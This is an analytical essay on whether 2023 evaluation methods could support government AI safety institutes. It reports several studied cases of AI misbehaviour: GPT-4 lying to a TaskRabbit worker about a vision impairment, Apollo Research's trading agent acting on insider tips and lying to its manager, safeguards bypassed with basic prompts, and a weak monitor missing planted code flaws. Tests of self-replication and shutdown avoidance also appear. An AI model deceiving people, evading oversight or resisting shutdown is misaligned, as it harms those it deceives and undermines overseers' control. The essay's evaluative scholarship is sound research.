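# Whether AI evaluation science in 2023 could support a government testing institute

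## What the institutes were asked to do and what an evaluation was in 2023

In early November 2023, Britain and the United States each announced a state institute to test the most advanced AI systems. The announcements came around the time of the British government's international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Britain's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The American institute (US AISI) was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

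Both institutes focused mainly on general-purpose models, especially the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT. These models learn from very large amounts of text and can then write, answer questions and write code. Their abilities emerge during training rather than being programmed one at a time, and some surprise the developer, so testing is one of the main ways to find out what a model can do.

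An evaluation is a systematic test of a safety-relevant property of an AI system. In 2023 only a few private organisations evaluated the leading models, and most of that work took place inside the companies that built them. Neither governments nor any other outsiders could verify the results, as the UK government noted in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper it put before Parliament.

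### Ability and tendency

Developers had long tested models for racial and gender bias, toxic language, truthfulness and the copying of copyrighted text. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed adding two kinds of test for harm on a far larger scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research non-profits.

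A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. These abilities include attacking computer systems, manipulating people, helping to build weapons and spreading copies of itself without human help. Google DeepMind was working on one such test, a game called "Make-me-say". The model receives a word and has to steer a conversation until its human partner, who does not know about the game, says it. The game measures how well the model can manipulate a person without the person noticing.

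An alignment evaluation tests whether a model tends to use its abilities in harmful or unintended ways. The simplest version is to ask a model whether it objects to being shut down. Shevlane and colleagues used this example to show that a narrow test may establish little, because a model that raises no objection in conversation might act differently when it has a real opportunity to stay running. They expected comprehensive alignment evaluations to be the hardest to build.

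They also proposed combining the two by treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that it is misused or misaligned. Under this rule, developers rely mostly on the capability test at first. If a model lacks the ability, its tendencies matter much less, but if it has the ability, the developer needs very strong evidence about how it will behave. In practice, early government work also leaned towards testing capabilities.

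### Four ways of testing

Three months after the summit, the UK AI Safety Institute described four techniques in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). It also published some of the work it had shown at the summit, which gives a fair idea of what each technique looked like at the time.

In an automated capability assessment, testers give many models a set of questions and score the answers. These assessments are broad, shallow and easy to repeat. In one, the institute's staff gave 101 microbiology questions to models from 2021 to 2023, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%.

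Red-teaming means having people probe a system for harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. At the UK institute, experts in a field spent time with a model and used the results of automated tests to guide where they looked. Working with the company Faculty AI, the institute found that users could immediately get past a model's safeguards with basic prompting and get help with a task that had both harmless and harmful uses. More sophisticated methods took a couple of hours, and people with fairly little skill could use them.

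Human uplift studies measure how much better people do with a model than with other means, such as web search. The comparison matters because a model that repeats what any search engine returns adds little danger. Before the summit, the institute found that models and web search often gave broadly the same level of information. In some cases the model could also coach the user and fix specific problems, which might help more than search, but it was frequently wrong, which might leave a novice worse off. In a separate project with the security firm Trail of Bits, experts split a cyber-attack into discrete tasks and compared models with expert performance on each one. This fell short of an uplift study because nobody measured how people did without a model. The conclusion that models might help novices with a limited number of tasks rested on expert judgement.

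Agent evaluations test models that can plan over several steps and use tools such as a web browser. To test ability, METR, a non-profit evaluator formerly called ARC Evals, told an agent to steal the login details of a student who had volunteered for the exercise. In one attempt the agent made a plan, researched the student accurately and drafted a convincing email, but failed to finish setting up an account to send it from. Apollo Research, another evaluator, tested tendency. It put a model in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio, told it that insider trading was illegal, and then gave it an insider tip while the company appeared to be in trouble. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and frequently lied about it to its manager afterwards. The UK AI Safety Institute cautioned that this was a single example in a simulated setting and gave no indication of how likely such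 behaviour was in real use. It said the summit material as a whole was meant to show a broad audience the state of the field, not to present robust research.

Four other terms are common in arguments about such tests. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools or further training to get a model to perform as well as it can. Weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is. Validity is how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. The microbiology questions may be a valid test of textbook knowledge but a poor test of whether a model could help someone grow a pathogen. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. False reassurance is unwarranted confidence that a system is safe because a test found no problems.

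### The British mandate and its disclaimers

The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had announced in April 2023 and funded with an initial £100 million. Its mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. The UK government gave it three functions: to develop and run evaluations, to drive basic research on AI safety, and to pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. Early evaluations would probably cover four areas:

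- dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime, biology, chemistry or disinformation
- societal impacts, including bias, manipulation and effects on democracy
- system safety and security, meaning how well safeguards stand up to attack
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

The government gave two main reasons for doing this work itself: companies' own safety research followed no common standard of quality, and only governments had the secret knowledge needed for tests related to national security. The government expected the evaluations to inform decisions and give early warning of some of the most concerning risks.

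The paper also limits these promises. The institute would not label any system safe, would not be responsible for decisions to release a model, and was not a regulator. The paper's definition of an evaluation excludes a pass or fail result and any condition on deployment. The government accepted that evaluations might not reveal the full limits of a model's abilities or prove that safeguards worked. Access to models depended on companies' voluntary pledges.

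In February 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute more bluntly called safety testing a nascent science with "virtually no established standards of best practice". It gave companies feedback without any warranty of accuracy and described its role as a secondary check. It had about two dozen researchers and could not test every new model, so it chose models partly by the computing power used in training, which it admitted was a rough proxy for risk. It kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that outside scientists could not fully check the work.

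### The American mandate

The American institute's brief leaned more towards standards. The White House, in *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), asked it to create guidelines, tools and benchmarks for evaluating dangerous capabilities, to run evaluations itself, and to write technical guidance for regulators considering new rules. The U.S. Department of Commerce, in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), added providing test environments for researchers to these tasks. NIST also set up a consortium of outside organisations, which it said in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) would help establish "a new measurement science".

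The institute was meant to support an executive order that President Biden had signed on 30 October, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order gave NIST 270 days to produce guidelines for red-teaming, but gave the Commerce Department only 90 days to start requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their red-team results. Until the guidelines existed, companies would report the results of whatever relevant tests they had chosen to run.

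Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to a later update to BABL AI's *U.S. Vice President Announces AI Initiatives* (2023). American testing before release is still voluntary. An executive order provides for classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and for participating developers to give the government access 30 days before release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026).

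### Certifying, warning and researching

A testing body might do any of three jobs. It might certify with confidence that a particular system is safe, warn that a model has a dangerous ability or is getting close to one, or organise research into better tests. Some of these jobs need more mature science than others, and much of the disagreement about the institutes comes from people having different jobs in mind.

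A mediocre test can support a warning, but certifying that a model lacks a dangerous ability requires a very good test and some knowledge of how good it is. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in five has a dangerous ability, and that a test detects it in half of those models and never gives a false alarm. A positive result then shows that the model has the ability, but a clean result lowers the probability only from 20% to about 11%. If the test caught 95% of cases, a clean result would lower it to about 1%.

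Certification also requires tests that cover the plausible routes to harm, results that hold in ordinary use, and a decision about how much ability is too much. In October 2024, a year after its launch, the UK AI Security Institute judged in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was still too nascent for certification. The institute had only begun to identify the thresholds at which an ability should trigger action. It also said it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw out anything close to the most that a determined user could get from a model.

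A test can meet a lower standard if it is used only as a warning, but a positive result still has to be evidence of danger, and real tests do give false alarms. A model may do well on biology questions and still be useless to a terrorist. One answer is to let a quick test trigger a more thorough one. The UK AI Security Institute described a pilot scheme in which automated tests take a few days and a surprising result leads to closer work by experts, which can last several weeks. A false alarm in the automated tests wastes some time, but a miss is more serious because the closer work may never happen. The institute listed this as an open problem. Trends can also serve as warnings. The rise from 5% to 60% on the microbiology questions was little help in judging whether any one model was dangerous, but it was a reasonable ground for watching the next one.

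Of the institutes' tasks, research depended least on how good existing tests were. It needed access to models, computing power and capable staff, and the weakness of current methods was a reason to do it. The British government planned to improve the science of evaluation while running existing tests.

On paper, the UK institute accepted the tasks of warning and research but declined certification. The American position was less clear-cut. The US institute had no power to approve or block a model, but it was to write guidance for regulators, and Biden's order treated robust, repeatable and standardised evaluations as a requirement for safe AI. Shevlane and colleagues went further. They recommended that policymakers require external audits of highly capable models, and they imagined mature regimes in which a risky training run could need approval from an outside auditor or regulator. However,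 they described the existing supply of external auditors as under-developed.

Hardly anyone involved claimed that the science was ready for that. NIST said in its consortium notice that the ability to evaluate AI systems needed specific improvements. In *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (May 2024), the U.S. Department of Commerce listed a lack of standard metrics and underdeveloped testing methods among the problems its institute had to address.

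People disagreed about what followed from this. Some thought imperfect tests were worth running immediately because they might catch something. Others thought a government's name would give people more confidence in the results than the tests justified, and still others saw the weakness of the science as the best reason to found an institute. Beth Barnes, the head of METR, told NIST that she was excited to support the consortium's efforts to advance evaluation science. In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute complained in *Safety first?* that the British approach was failing to provide appropriate assurance that AI systems were safe. It proposed testing systems in the settings where people use them, together with each sector's regulators, and replacing voluntary access with legal powers.

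## The case that existing tests were good enough to begin

The case for starting government testing in 2023 is that tests too weak to show a model was safe could still reveal dangers that a government could act on. If a model breaks into a test computer while an evaluator watches, the evaluator knows the model can break into that computer, even if the test has flaws. The evaluator learns much less if the model fails, because it might have succeeded with a better prompt, another tool or a second attempt.

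### What a weak test can detect

Suppose again that one model in five has a dangerous ability, but that the test is worse. It detects the ability in only 30% of the models that have it and wrongly reports it in 3% of those that don't. A positive result raises the probability that a model has the ability from 20% to about 71%, while a clean result lowers it only to about 15%. An official could reasonably act on positive results while giving clean ones almost no weight.

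The value of an alarm depends on the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate, which here is ten to one. Weak elicitation lowers the detection rate but has little effect on the false-alarm rate, since poor prompting seldom makes a model succeed at something it cannot do. Shevlane and colleagues noted that OpenAI's GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that getting it to write out its reasoning step by step significantly improved its performance. Tests during those months might have missed some of GPT-3's abilities, but the tasks it completed would still have been evidence of what it could do.

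The argument fails when false alarms are common. If the same test also flagged 30% of harmless models, a positive result would leave the probability at 20%, where it started. This could easily happen if evaluators test something much easier than the harmful act, such as answering written questions about biology, because a demonstration is strong evidence that a model can do the task it performed but weaker evidence about anything beyond that task.

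Waiting for the methods to mature would also have left governments dependent in the meantime on the companies' own tests, which had the same weaknesses. Companies were releasing models in 2023 whether or not governments tested them.

### Why regulators would need evaluations

Shevlane and colleagues pointed out that safety rules for food, drugs, airliners and cars all rely on tools for assessing new products. Many proposals for governing AI, including the draft EU AI Act, concentrated on risky uses. But a general-purpose model with dangerous abilities could cause harm even in a setting that looks low-risk, so regulators would also have to examine the model itself. The main alternative to evaluation was theoretical work, such as studying the incentives that act on a model during training. Shevlane and colleagues saw a place for this but considered evaluation one of the main tools available.

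"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed using evaluation results to inform decisions about training, release, security and what developers tell outsiders. Before a large training run, a developer would test smaller or earlier models and try to forecast what the new one would be able to do. It would then repeat the tests at intervals during the run. If the results were worrying, the developer could study the cause, change the training method, train a smaller model or pause. An imperfect test could help with these decisions because a developer needs only reasonable grounds for concern to take any of these steps.

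The paper closes with four requests to policymakers:

- track the development of dangerous capabilities and progress in alignment, possibly through a formal process for reporting evaluation results
- invest in outside evaluators, and create places for developers, academics and officials to discuss the tests
- require external audits of highly capable general-purpose systems, including audits of developers' own risk assessments
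- build evaluations into the regulation of deployment, and make clear that developers should not deploy models that pose extreme risks.

Governments could have started on the first two with the methods of 2023. The last two are much harder because they require someone to judge whether a model is safe enough. Shevlane and colleagues called evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and listed excessive trust in the results among its limitations.

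### What experts agreed on

Many specialists shared this enthusiasm for testing. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts how strongly they agreed or disagreed with 50 proposed practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, 51 of them replied, a response rate of 55.4%.

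Ninety-eight percent of respondents agreed that companies should run dangerous-capability evaluations, and nobody disagreed. The same share agreed that companies should commission outside audits of powerful models before deployment. Company staff made up about half the sample and, averaged over all 50 practices, were more favourable than academics or people from civil society. This counts against the idea that outsiders were pressing for tests that developers thought pointless.

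The survey is much weaker evidence that the tests were ready. Schuett and colleagues chose respondents partly for their record in this field, and acknowledged that they probably favoured people they already knew. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, seven had also co-written the earlier proposal, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, as had two of the survey's own authors. The survey's statements were abstract and gave no dates, so one respondent may have been thinking of the present and another of several years later. At a workshop Schuett and colleagues held with some of the invited experts, participants listed the lack of suitable criteria for audits and dangerous-capability evaluations among the main obstacles to best practice.

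Respondents were also less enthusiastic about involving governments than about testing. On a scale from −2 to 2, dangerous-capability evaluations scored an average of 1.9, but notifying a state body before deploying a powerful model scored 0.9, one of the five lowest results. Company staff gave notification an average of 0.5, although the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. The survey had no question on whether a state institute should do the testing.

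### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

By then, ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, had already tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release. It checked whether the models could obtain money and computing power, copy themselves and keep operating without human help. According to Business Insider, OpenAI's early assessment found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

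In a famous episode from this work, GPT-4 persuaded a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do small jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. Journalists including Joseph Cox of Vice reported the story.

ARC Evals' fuller account, *The TaskRabbit example*, describes a good deal of human help. The researchers told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a person to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no working browser, so a researcher carried out its commands by hand, was fairly forgiving when they were ambiguous, and described the resulting pages in text.

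The model wrote the job description, offered $20 and chose a worker, who opened the account. When the model tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA and proposed passing the problem to a second copy of itself. The researcher replaced its reasoning with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The model went back to the worker, who solved one puzzle and, when given another, asked whether it was a robot. Although nobody had told it to lie, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal what it was and should make up an excuse. The worker solved the second puzzle, and the model left a five-star review and a 10% tip, but the CAPTCHA had expired by the time it returned to the login page. The researcher then ended the exercise. Business Insider's version ends when the worker provides the answer.

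The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected to the way people told this story because the model had received so much human help, according to the blog essay *Modern-day Ghost Stories*. The essay's author had first wondered how a system that couldn't solve a CAPTCHA could manage online payments. The transcript shows that researchers had supplied the card and the account and that one of them was operating the browser, which largely answers the question.

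Mitchell's objection is strong against the claim that GPT-4 devised and ran the scheme by itself. It is weaker against the narrower claim that GPT-4 could invent a plausible lie during a conversation and use it on a real person who then continued to help, because the model did produce the lie. But this was a single conversation with one worker, so it doesn't show how often the model would lie or how often people would believe it.

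ARC Evals researchers deliberately helped when an agent got stuck for reasons that seemed fairly trivial, because they wanted to explore abilities just beyond the reach of current models. This is a sensible way to look for early warnings, since developers soon fix problems like a missing browser. But readers need to know exactly what the researchers contributed, and most of the misunderstanding came from retellings that left this out.

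### Twelve tasks for autonomous agents

In the team's first public report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), the researchers no longer helped agents that got stuck and intervened only when a model refused to continue. They built four agents by connecting language models to software that let the models act on a computer, then gave the agents 12 tasks related to acquiring resources, copying themselves and adapting to unfamiliar problems. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on harder ones. The phishing exercise that the British government later showed at Bletchley came from the same line of work.

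These results show what the agents could already do and leave plenty of room for improvement, so evaluators can repeat the tasks on later models and see how many more they complete. Shevlane and colleagues had asked for tests with a wide range of difficulty for this reason.

The agents' failures were much less useful as reassurance. Kinniment and colleagues wrote that the results did not set an upper limit on the risk. They thought further training could make the same models considerably more competent as agents, and that the tests gave no good assurance about the next generation of models. ARC Evals called the report a pilot study and said its general aim was to give early warning of dangerous capabilities.

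Overriding refusals removed an obstacle that an ordinary user would meet. Whether that was fair depends on how easily a determined user could get past the refusals, and the British government had been testing that.

### What the British demonstrations added

The UK AI Safety Institute's work with Faculty AI supports the decision to override refusals. Users got past safeguards immediately with basic prompts, and the Institute added that in some cases they did not need to, because the safeguards did not trigger when users asked for harmful information. It is hard to see how this finding could be a false alarm, since a safeguard has failed if a user gets past it. However, the exercise did not establish whether the answers would have helped someone cause serious harm.

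The cyber study with Trail of Bits is less convincing, because it had no baseline of people working without a model and specialists only estimated how much a novice would gain. In related work, a model created a highly convincing false identity for a simulated social network, and the institute thought someone could produce thousands of these with little time or effort. This shows that the model could write the material, but not that anyone on a real network would believe it or change their mind because of it.

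The microbiology questions are better evidence of a trend. With 101 questions, chance could move a score of 60% by about ten percentage points in either direction, which is far too little to explain the rise from about 5%. Models had become much better at answering these questions in two years. Controlled uplift studies are better suited to showing how much that improvement would help a person in a laboratory.

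The phishing agent's test gave useful information although the agent drafted its email but never managed to send it. The agent received a single instruction and needed little help after that. The institute generally thought such agents regularly got stuck and were not good enough at fooling people. Recording only the final failure would have missed that the agent could already do the research and writing, and that much of what remained was routine computer work. But one volunteer student and a few attempts cannot show how often even those first stages would succeed.

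Two less dramatic demonstrations were better designed. In one, the institute gave a model profiles of teenagers and asked for career advice. For a teenager interested in French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent. If they were less affluent, it recommended becoming a diplomat 13% of the time and a historian 74% of the time. The institute changed only the family background and compared the model's answers with each other, so it did not need a human baseline. The teenagers were invented, though, and real users would give an app far more varied information.

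In the other, Redwood Research had a strong model write code containing deliberate security flaws and a weaker model look for them. The weaker model missed the flaws around half the time. The experiment was a toy version of a future problem in which people rely on weaker systems to supervise stronger ones. The result was a reason to study that kind of supervision, but it could not be used to estimate a failure rate for real software.

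The summit also included Apollo Research's trading agent, which tested a model's tendencies rather than its abilities. The institute had offered all of this material as demonstrations rather than robust research. Shevlane and colleagues had recommended demonstrations of this kind, accompanied by evaluation results as evidence of rigour. Most of them succeeded as demonstrations, giving governments several specific things to investigate, though no one could have used them to approve or ban a model.

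### A warning that led to action

The clearest case of a test changing what a company did comes from biology. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (July 2023) describes six months of work in which leading biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours testing the company's model. The experts first defined what sort of information would be dangerous, how someone would have to combine it, and how accurate and frequent it would need to be. These criteria mattered because causing harm usually takes many correct pieces of information, so a single alarming answer proves little. The experts then learned how to get round the model's safeguards, using a secure version without the monitoring that applied to the public product.

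Anthropic found that the model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert level. Such answers were infrequent in most of the areas it studied but more common in others, and larger models appeared more capable. It concluded that models without safeguards could speed up attempts to misuse biology and let someone do things they could not do with the internet alone. It judged both effects to be probably small at the time but growing fairly quickly, and thought serious risks could arrive within two or three years.

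Anthropic also found that simple changes to training reduced harmful answers and that automatic filters made it harder to collect the many pieces of information an attacker would need. It said it had put these measures into its public model. Anthropic could act without a mature science of evaluation because it had credible evidence of a problem and a response that took relatively little effort.

Outsiders can draw only limited conclusions from the exercise. Anthropic had not yet compared the model with a search engine, an experiment it called very important, so its claim about what the model added beyond the internet rested on judgement. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and it kept the detailed findings private because they were sensitive. Readers of the TaskRabbit transcript can see where a researcher stepped in and judge what the model achieved, but only a small group could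 check the biology results in that way.

Anthropic proposed setting up new, impartial third parties to carry out national security evaluations and protect the information involved. It was already briefing governments on its findings. A state institute with security-cleared staff could do the evaluations, starting by repeating the companies' most worrying tests to check whether it got the same results.

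## The case that the tests could not bear a government's authority

At the White House, before signing his executive order, President Biden said companies must share independent test results on their large AI systems "to prove they pose no national security or safety risk", TIME reported. This demanded more than early warnings, and no evaluator could provide such proof in 2023. Beth Barnes of METR thought her team would probably become less sure of its assessments as models improved.

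Some critics thought the methods were too immature and needed years of research. Others thought that even excellent tests of a model on its own could never settle whether it was safe, because so much depends on who uses it and what for.

### The House Science Committee's letter

On 14 December 2023, six weeks after the announcement of the American institute, members of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology wrote to NIST, which planned to fund outside research through the institute. They asked how it would choose the recipients. Their main worry was that recipients might not follow the best practices of science, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023).

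The members wrote that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and lacked the quality that comes from revising work after experts criticise it. They also described significant disagreement about the field's scope, taxonomies and definitions. They did not want public money to go to research that did little to reduce risks, used evaluation methods without validity or was shielded by corporate secrecy. They warned that new suites of evaluations could take years to develop.

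The charge about definitions is the easiest to confirm, because evaluators agreed with it. In comments to NIST, Apollo Research wrote that there were few authoritative or widely recognised definitions in the field, and asked the agency to define evaluation, red-teaming and benchmarking. The lack of definitions was a practical problem for the reports that Biden's order would require, because one company might report months of work by biosecurity experts and another a few days of work by contractors under the same name.

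*Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023), a repost of a news story, reports that the letter's footnotes cited a report on AI and biological risks by the think tank RAND as an example of research that had not passed peer review. It also reports that RAND was among the groups NIST planned to fund. RAND's spokeswoman said the committee had misrepresented the think tank. Unreviewed findings aren't necessarily wrong, and AI researchers routinely publish before review. But an official has little basis for judging such findings when the details are too sensitive to publish, as they often are in work on biological weapons.

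The members also cited a 2023 paper on "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. In it, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jumps depended mainly on how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if it completes all ten. If its success rate on each step rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%, its success rate on the whole task goes from about 0.1% to 11% and then to 60%. The model improved steadily, but anyone looking only at the final score would see a sudden leap. This was a useful warning about what to measure for an institute that existed to minimise surprise. It offered less reassurance about the danger itself, since an attacker who needs all ten steps does gain most of the benefit at the end.

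The paper is also some evidence against the charge that the field did not correct itself. Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed noted in *2023 December "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2023) that it had just won an outstanding-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. However, the award came from the wider machine-learning community, and the members were complaining specifically about AI safety research.

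The members asked for a staff briefing while NIST set up the institute, and wanted its grants to meet the usual standards of science. They did not ask for the institute to be closed. The research organisation Data & Society accepted the letter's criticisms. Its *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) argued that because the methods were contested and lacked scientific validity, NIST had the important task of building a consensus on better ones. The letter does count against founding an institute by mostly funding groups that already cited one another, because their findings would have gained a government's endorsement without new scrutiny.

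### Anthropic's difficulties with its own tests

Two months before the letter, Anthropic, a leading developer, had described how easily tests could mislead it. Its *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) covers the company's experience with tests, from the easiest kind to the hardest, which was an audit by ARC.

Even the easiest test to run, MMLU, had problems. It is a popular multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from mathematics to law. Because it was widely used, models might have seen the questions during training. Companies ran it in different ways, some of which were known to raise scores, and some questions had wrong answers in the key or no right answer. Small changes in formatting could change the result by about 5%.

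The most instructive case was BBQ, a test of social bias that covers nine kinds of prejudice. Its bias score runs from −1 (strongly anti-stereotyped answers) to 1 (strongly stereotyped answers), with 0 meaning no bias. Anthropic spent months comparing BBQ with similar tests before deciding that it was a good measure, and one of its best engineers needed a full week to get it running. Some of the company's models then scored 0, and staff were optimistic that they had made progress. One of BBQ's main developers, who worked at Anthropic, asked whether they had checked that the models were answering the questions at all. The models were not answering them, and a model that gives no answers shows no bias in either direction, so it gets a perfect score despite being useless.

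The error was easy to fix once someone had thought of it, and a competent institute would add the same check to its own procedures. But noticing the error took someone who knew the test intimately. An official who received only the score would have had no reason to doubt it and might have announced that the model was unbiased.

Tests built by outsiders brought other problems. BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tests by more than 450 authors, was hard to install, slow to run and contained bugs, including one in its own version of BBQ. Anthropic gave up on it. HELM, a set of tests run by Stanford University, needed much less work from Anthropic, but its staff prompted every developer's model in the same way. Anthropic had trained its model Claude with a particular conversation format, and without it Claude sometimes gave uncharacteristic answers. The uniform prompts therefore gave a misleading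 picture of Claude. This is a problem for any standards agency, because identical conditions are usually what makes results comparable.

Anthropic also paid people to talk to two models and choose the more helpful or harmless one. The results varied with how creative and motivated these people were, and a model could seem harmless by refusing to help with anything. Nobody could say what score would make a model helpful and harmless enough.

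The company called red-teaming for national security threats "more art than science" because testers had no standard process. Some testers needed security clearances, which could prevent them from telling the developer what they had found. Testing also created a legal risk if the model produced legally controlled information.

Anthropic had some success using models to write new tests in minutes instead of days or months. People still had to check the questions, and the models could pass on their own biases and errors. In early 2026, *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) described a growing body of work on a related problem, the reliability of the people and AI systems that judge models' answers.

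This is one company's account of its own models, but it is credible partly because it includes an embarrassing mistake. Bugs and slow software should worry a government less than the other problems, because money and engineers can fix them. Knowing that a score of 0 is suspicious, or that a model needs a certain format, takes people who understand both the test and the model. In 2023, an institute that bought ready-made tests and published the scores would have been a bad idea, but one that hired such people and gave them time to investigate odd results would have had a reasonable chance of avoiding these mistakes.

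Anthropic's figures also support the House members' warning about time. Eight people built BBQ over six months, with about two person-years of work. A suite of such tests covering cyber-attacks, biology, manipulation and loss of control could easily have taken several years.

### How mature a field needs to be

A company that loses money because it fails a government test may well go to court. Apollo Research, the evaluator behind the insider-trading demonstration at Bletchley, argued in *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024) that existing evaluations could not yet withstand that kind of scrutiny. It described three stages that most scientific and engineering fields pass through, using aviation as its example.

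In a nascent field, people are still defining basic terms and trying out procedures, as early aviators did when their main concern was getting planes to fly reliably. In a maturing field, companies, academics and officials informally agree on good practice, but the agreement is too loose to support comprehensive laws. Apollo compared this stage to aviation between about 1920 and 1950, which included the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 and the founding of the International Civil Aviation Organization in 1944. A mature field, as aviation became after about 1960, has formal standards, statistical estimates of confidence and clear consequences for each result. Apollo considered tests for dangerous capabilities very young, although tests for bias and fairness had a longer history.

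Apollo thought a mature field should be able to answer six questions about an evaluation:

- What exactly does it measure, and do experts agree that this is a good way to measure it?
- How much of the range of possible inputs does it cover?
- Do the results hold under different conditions?
- Does repeating the test give the same result?
- Does it give a statistical guarantee, for example that a bad outcome will happen less than once in 10,000 uses under normal conditions?
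- How accurately do results on today's systems predict the behaviour of future ones?

In 2023 the field was far from being able to guarantee that a model would rarely produce a bad outcome. If an evaluator runs a test 100 times and never sees the bad outcome, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. Those runs also have to resemble normal use, so the result would not cover a determined attacker. The British demonstrations, with their single volunteer and 101 microbiology questions, fell far short of this standard, though nobody had designed them to meet it.

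Apollo's own dates weaken any argument that governments should have waited. The United States passed the Air Commerce Act more than thirty years before aviation became mature on Apollo's timeline, and officials and engineers developed the standards together during those years. But early aviation regulators could learn from their errors much faster than an AI institute could from some of its own. When an aircraft crashes, everyone learns that something was wrong, and investigators can often find out what. A mistaken assurance that a model could not help with a biological attack might go unnoticed until someone used the model for one.

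In the discussion of *We need a science of evals* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, one reader argued that Apollo's emphasis on standards missed the point, because science is guided by prediction and the real problem with language models was how little anyone could predict about them. This is a good objection, since two laboratories can follow the same standard, get the same score and still be unable to predict what the model will do next week. Only the last of Apollo's six questions is mainly about prediction, although reliable answers to the others would help with it.

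### Old methods in a new field

Researchers who had studied AI evaluation for years found parts of Apollo's proposal familiar. A newsletter for their field, *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024), applauded the initiative but added comments on "culture, history, and reinventing the wheel".

In *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), the Cambridge researcher Burden called the current state of AI evaluation "dangerously flawed" and argued that evaluators should learn from psychology and studies of animal minds. Solving 80% of the mazes in a test, for example, is weak evidence of a system's ability unless one knows how hard the mazes were. Burden prefers to find out which features make a maze difficult and report, for instance, the largest maze the system can reliably solve. That result doesn't depend on the mix of mazes in the test, and it helps to predict performance on new ones. By the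 same reasoning, the British microbiology scores did not establish what sort of biological problem the models could now handle. Psychologists have been writing about how to justify such inferences since at least the 1950s.

Methods for testing people and animals are hard to apply to AI models. Many psychological tests compare one person with a large population, but there are only a few leading models, and developers keep replacing them. Animal experiments can depend on instincts that software lacks. For example, a study showing that newborn chicks understand that hidden objects still exist relied on their tendency to follow an object they have imprinted on. Burden acknowledged these limits and recommended measuring models against fixed standards instead of against each other.

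The complaint about reinventing known methods is only partly fair to Apollo, which had credited earlier work on fairness testing, benchmarks and auditing. In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) found that several traditions of evaluation had often developed in isolation, used conflicting terms and overlooked each other's contributions. This resembles what the House members had said about self-referential findings and disputed definitions, but it applies to AI evaluation as a whole.

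If much of the necessary knowledge already existed in older fields, an institute could have hired people from those fields and made progress faster than the House members feared. But evaluation did not improve quickly across AI as a whole. In March 2025, *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* still concluded that leaderboards, benchmarks and audits together fell short of robust and meaningful evaluation.

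### Why a model's safety depends on its use

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised an objection that better methods would not resolve. They argued that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without saying where and how people will use it. They compared making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can misuse.

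Their simplest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may be an ordinary message about a work deadline. The harmful part is the web page or file, which is not given to the model, so the model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

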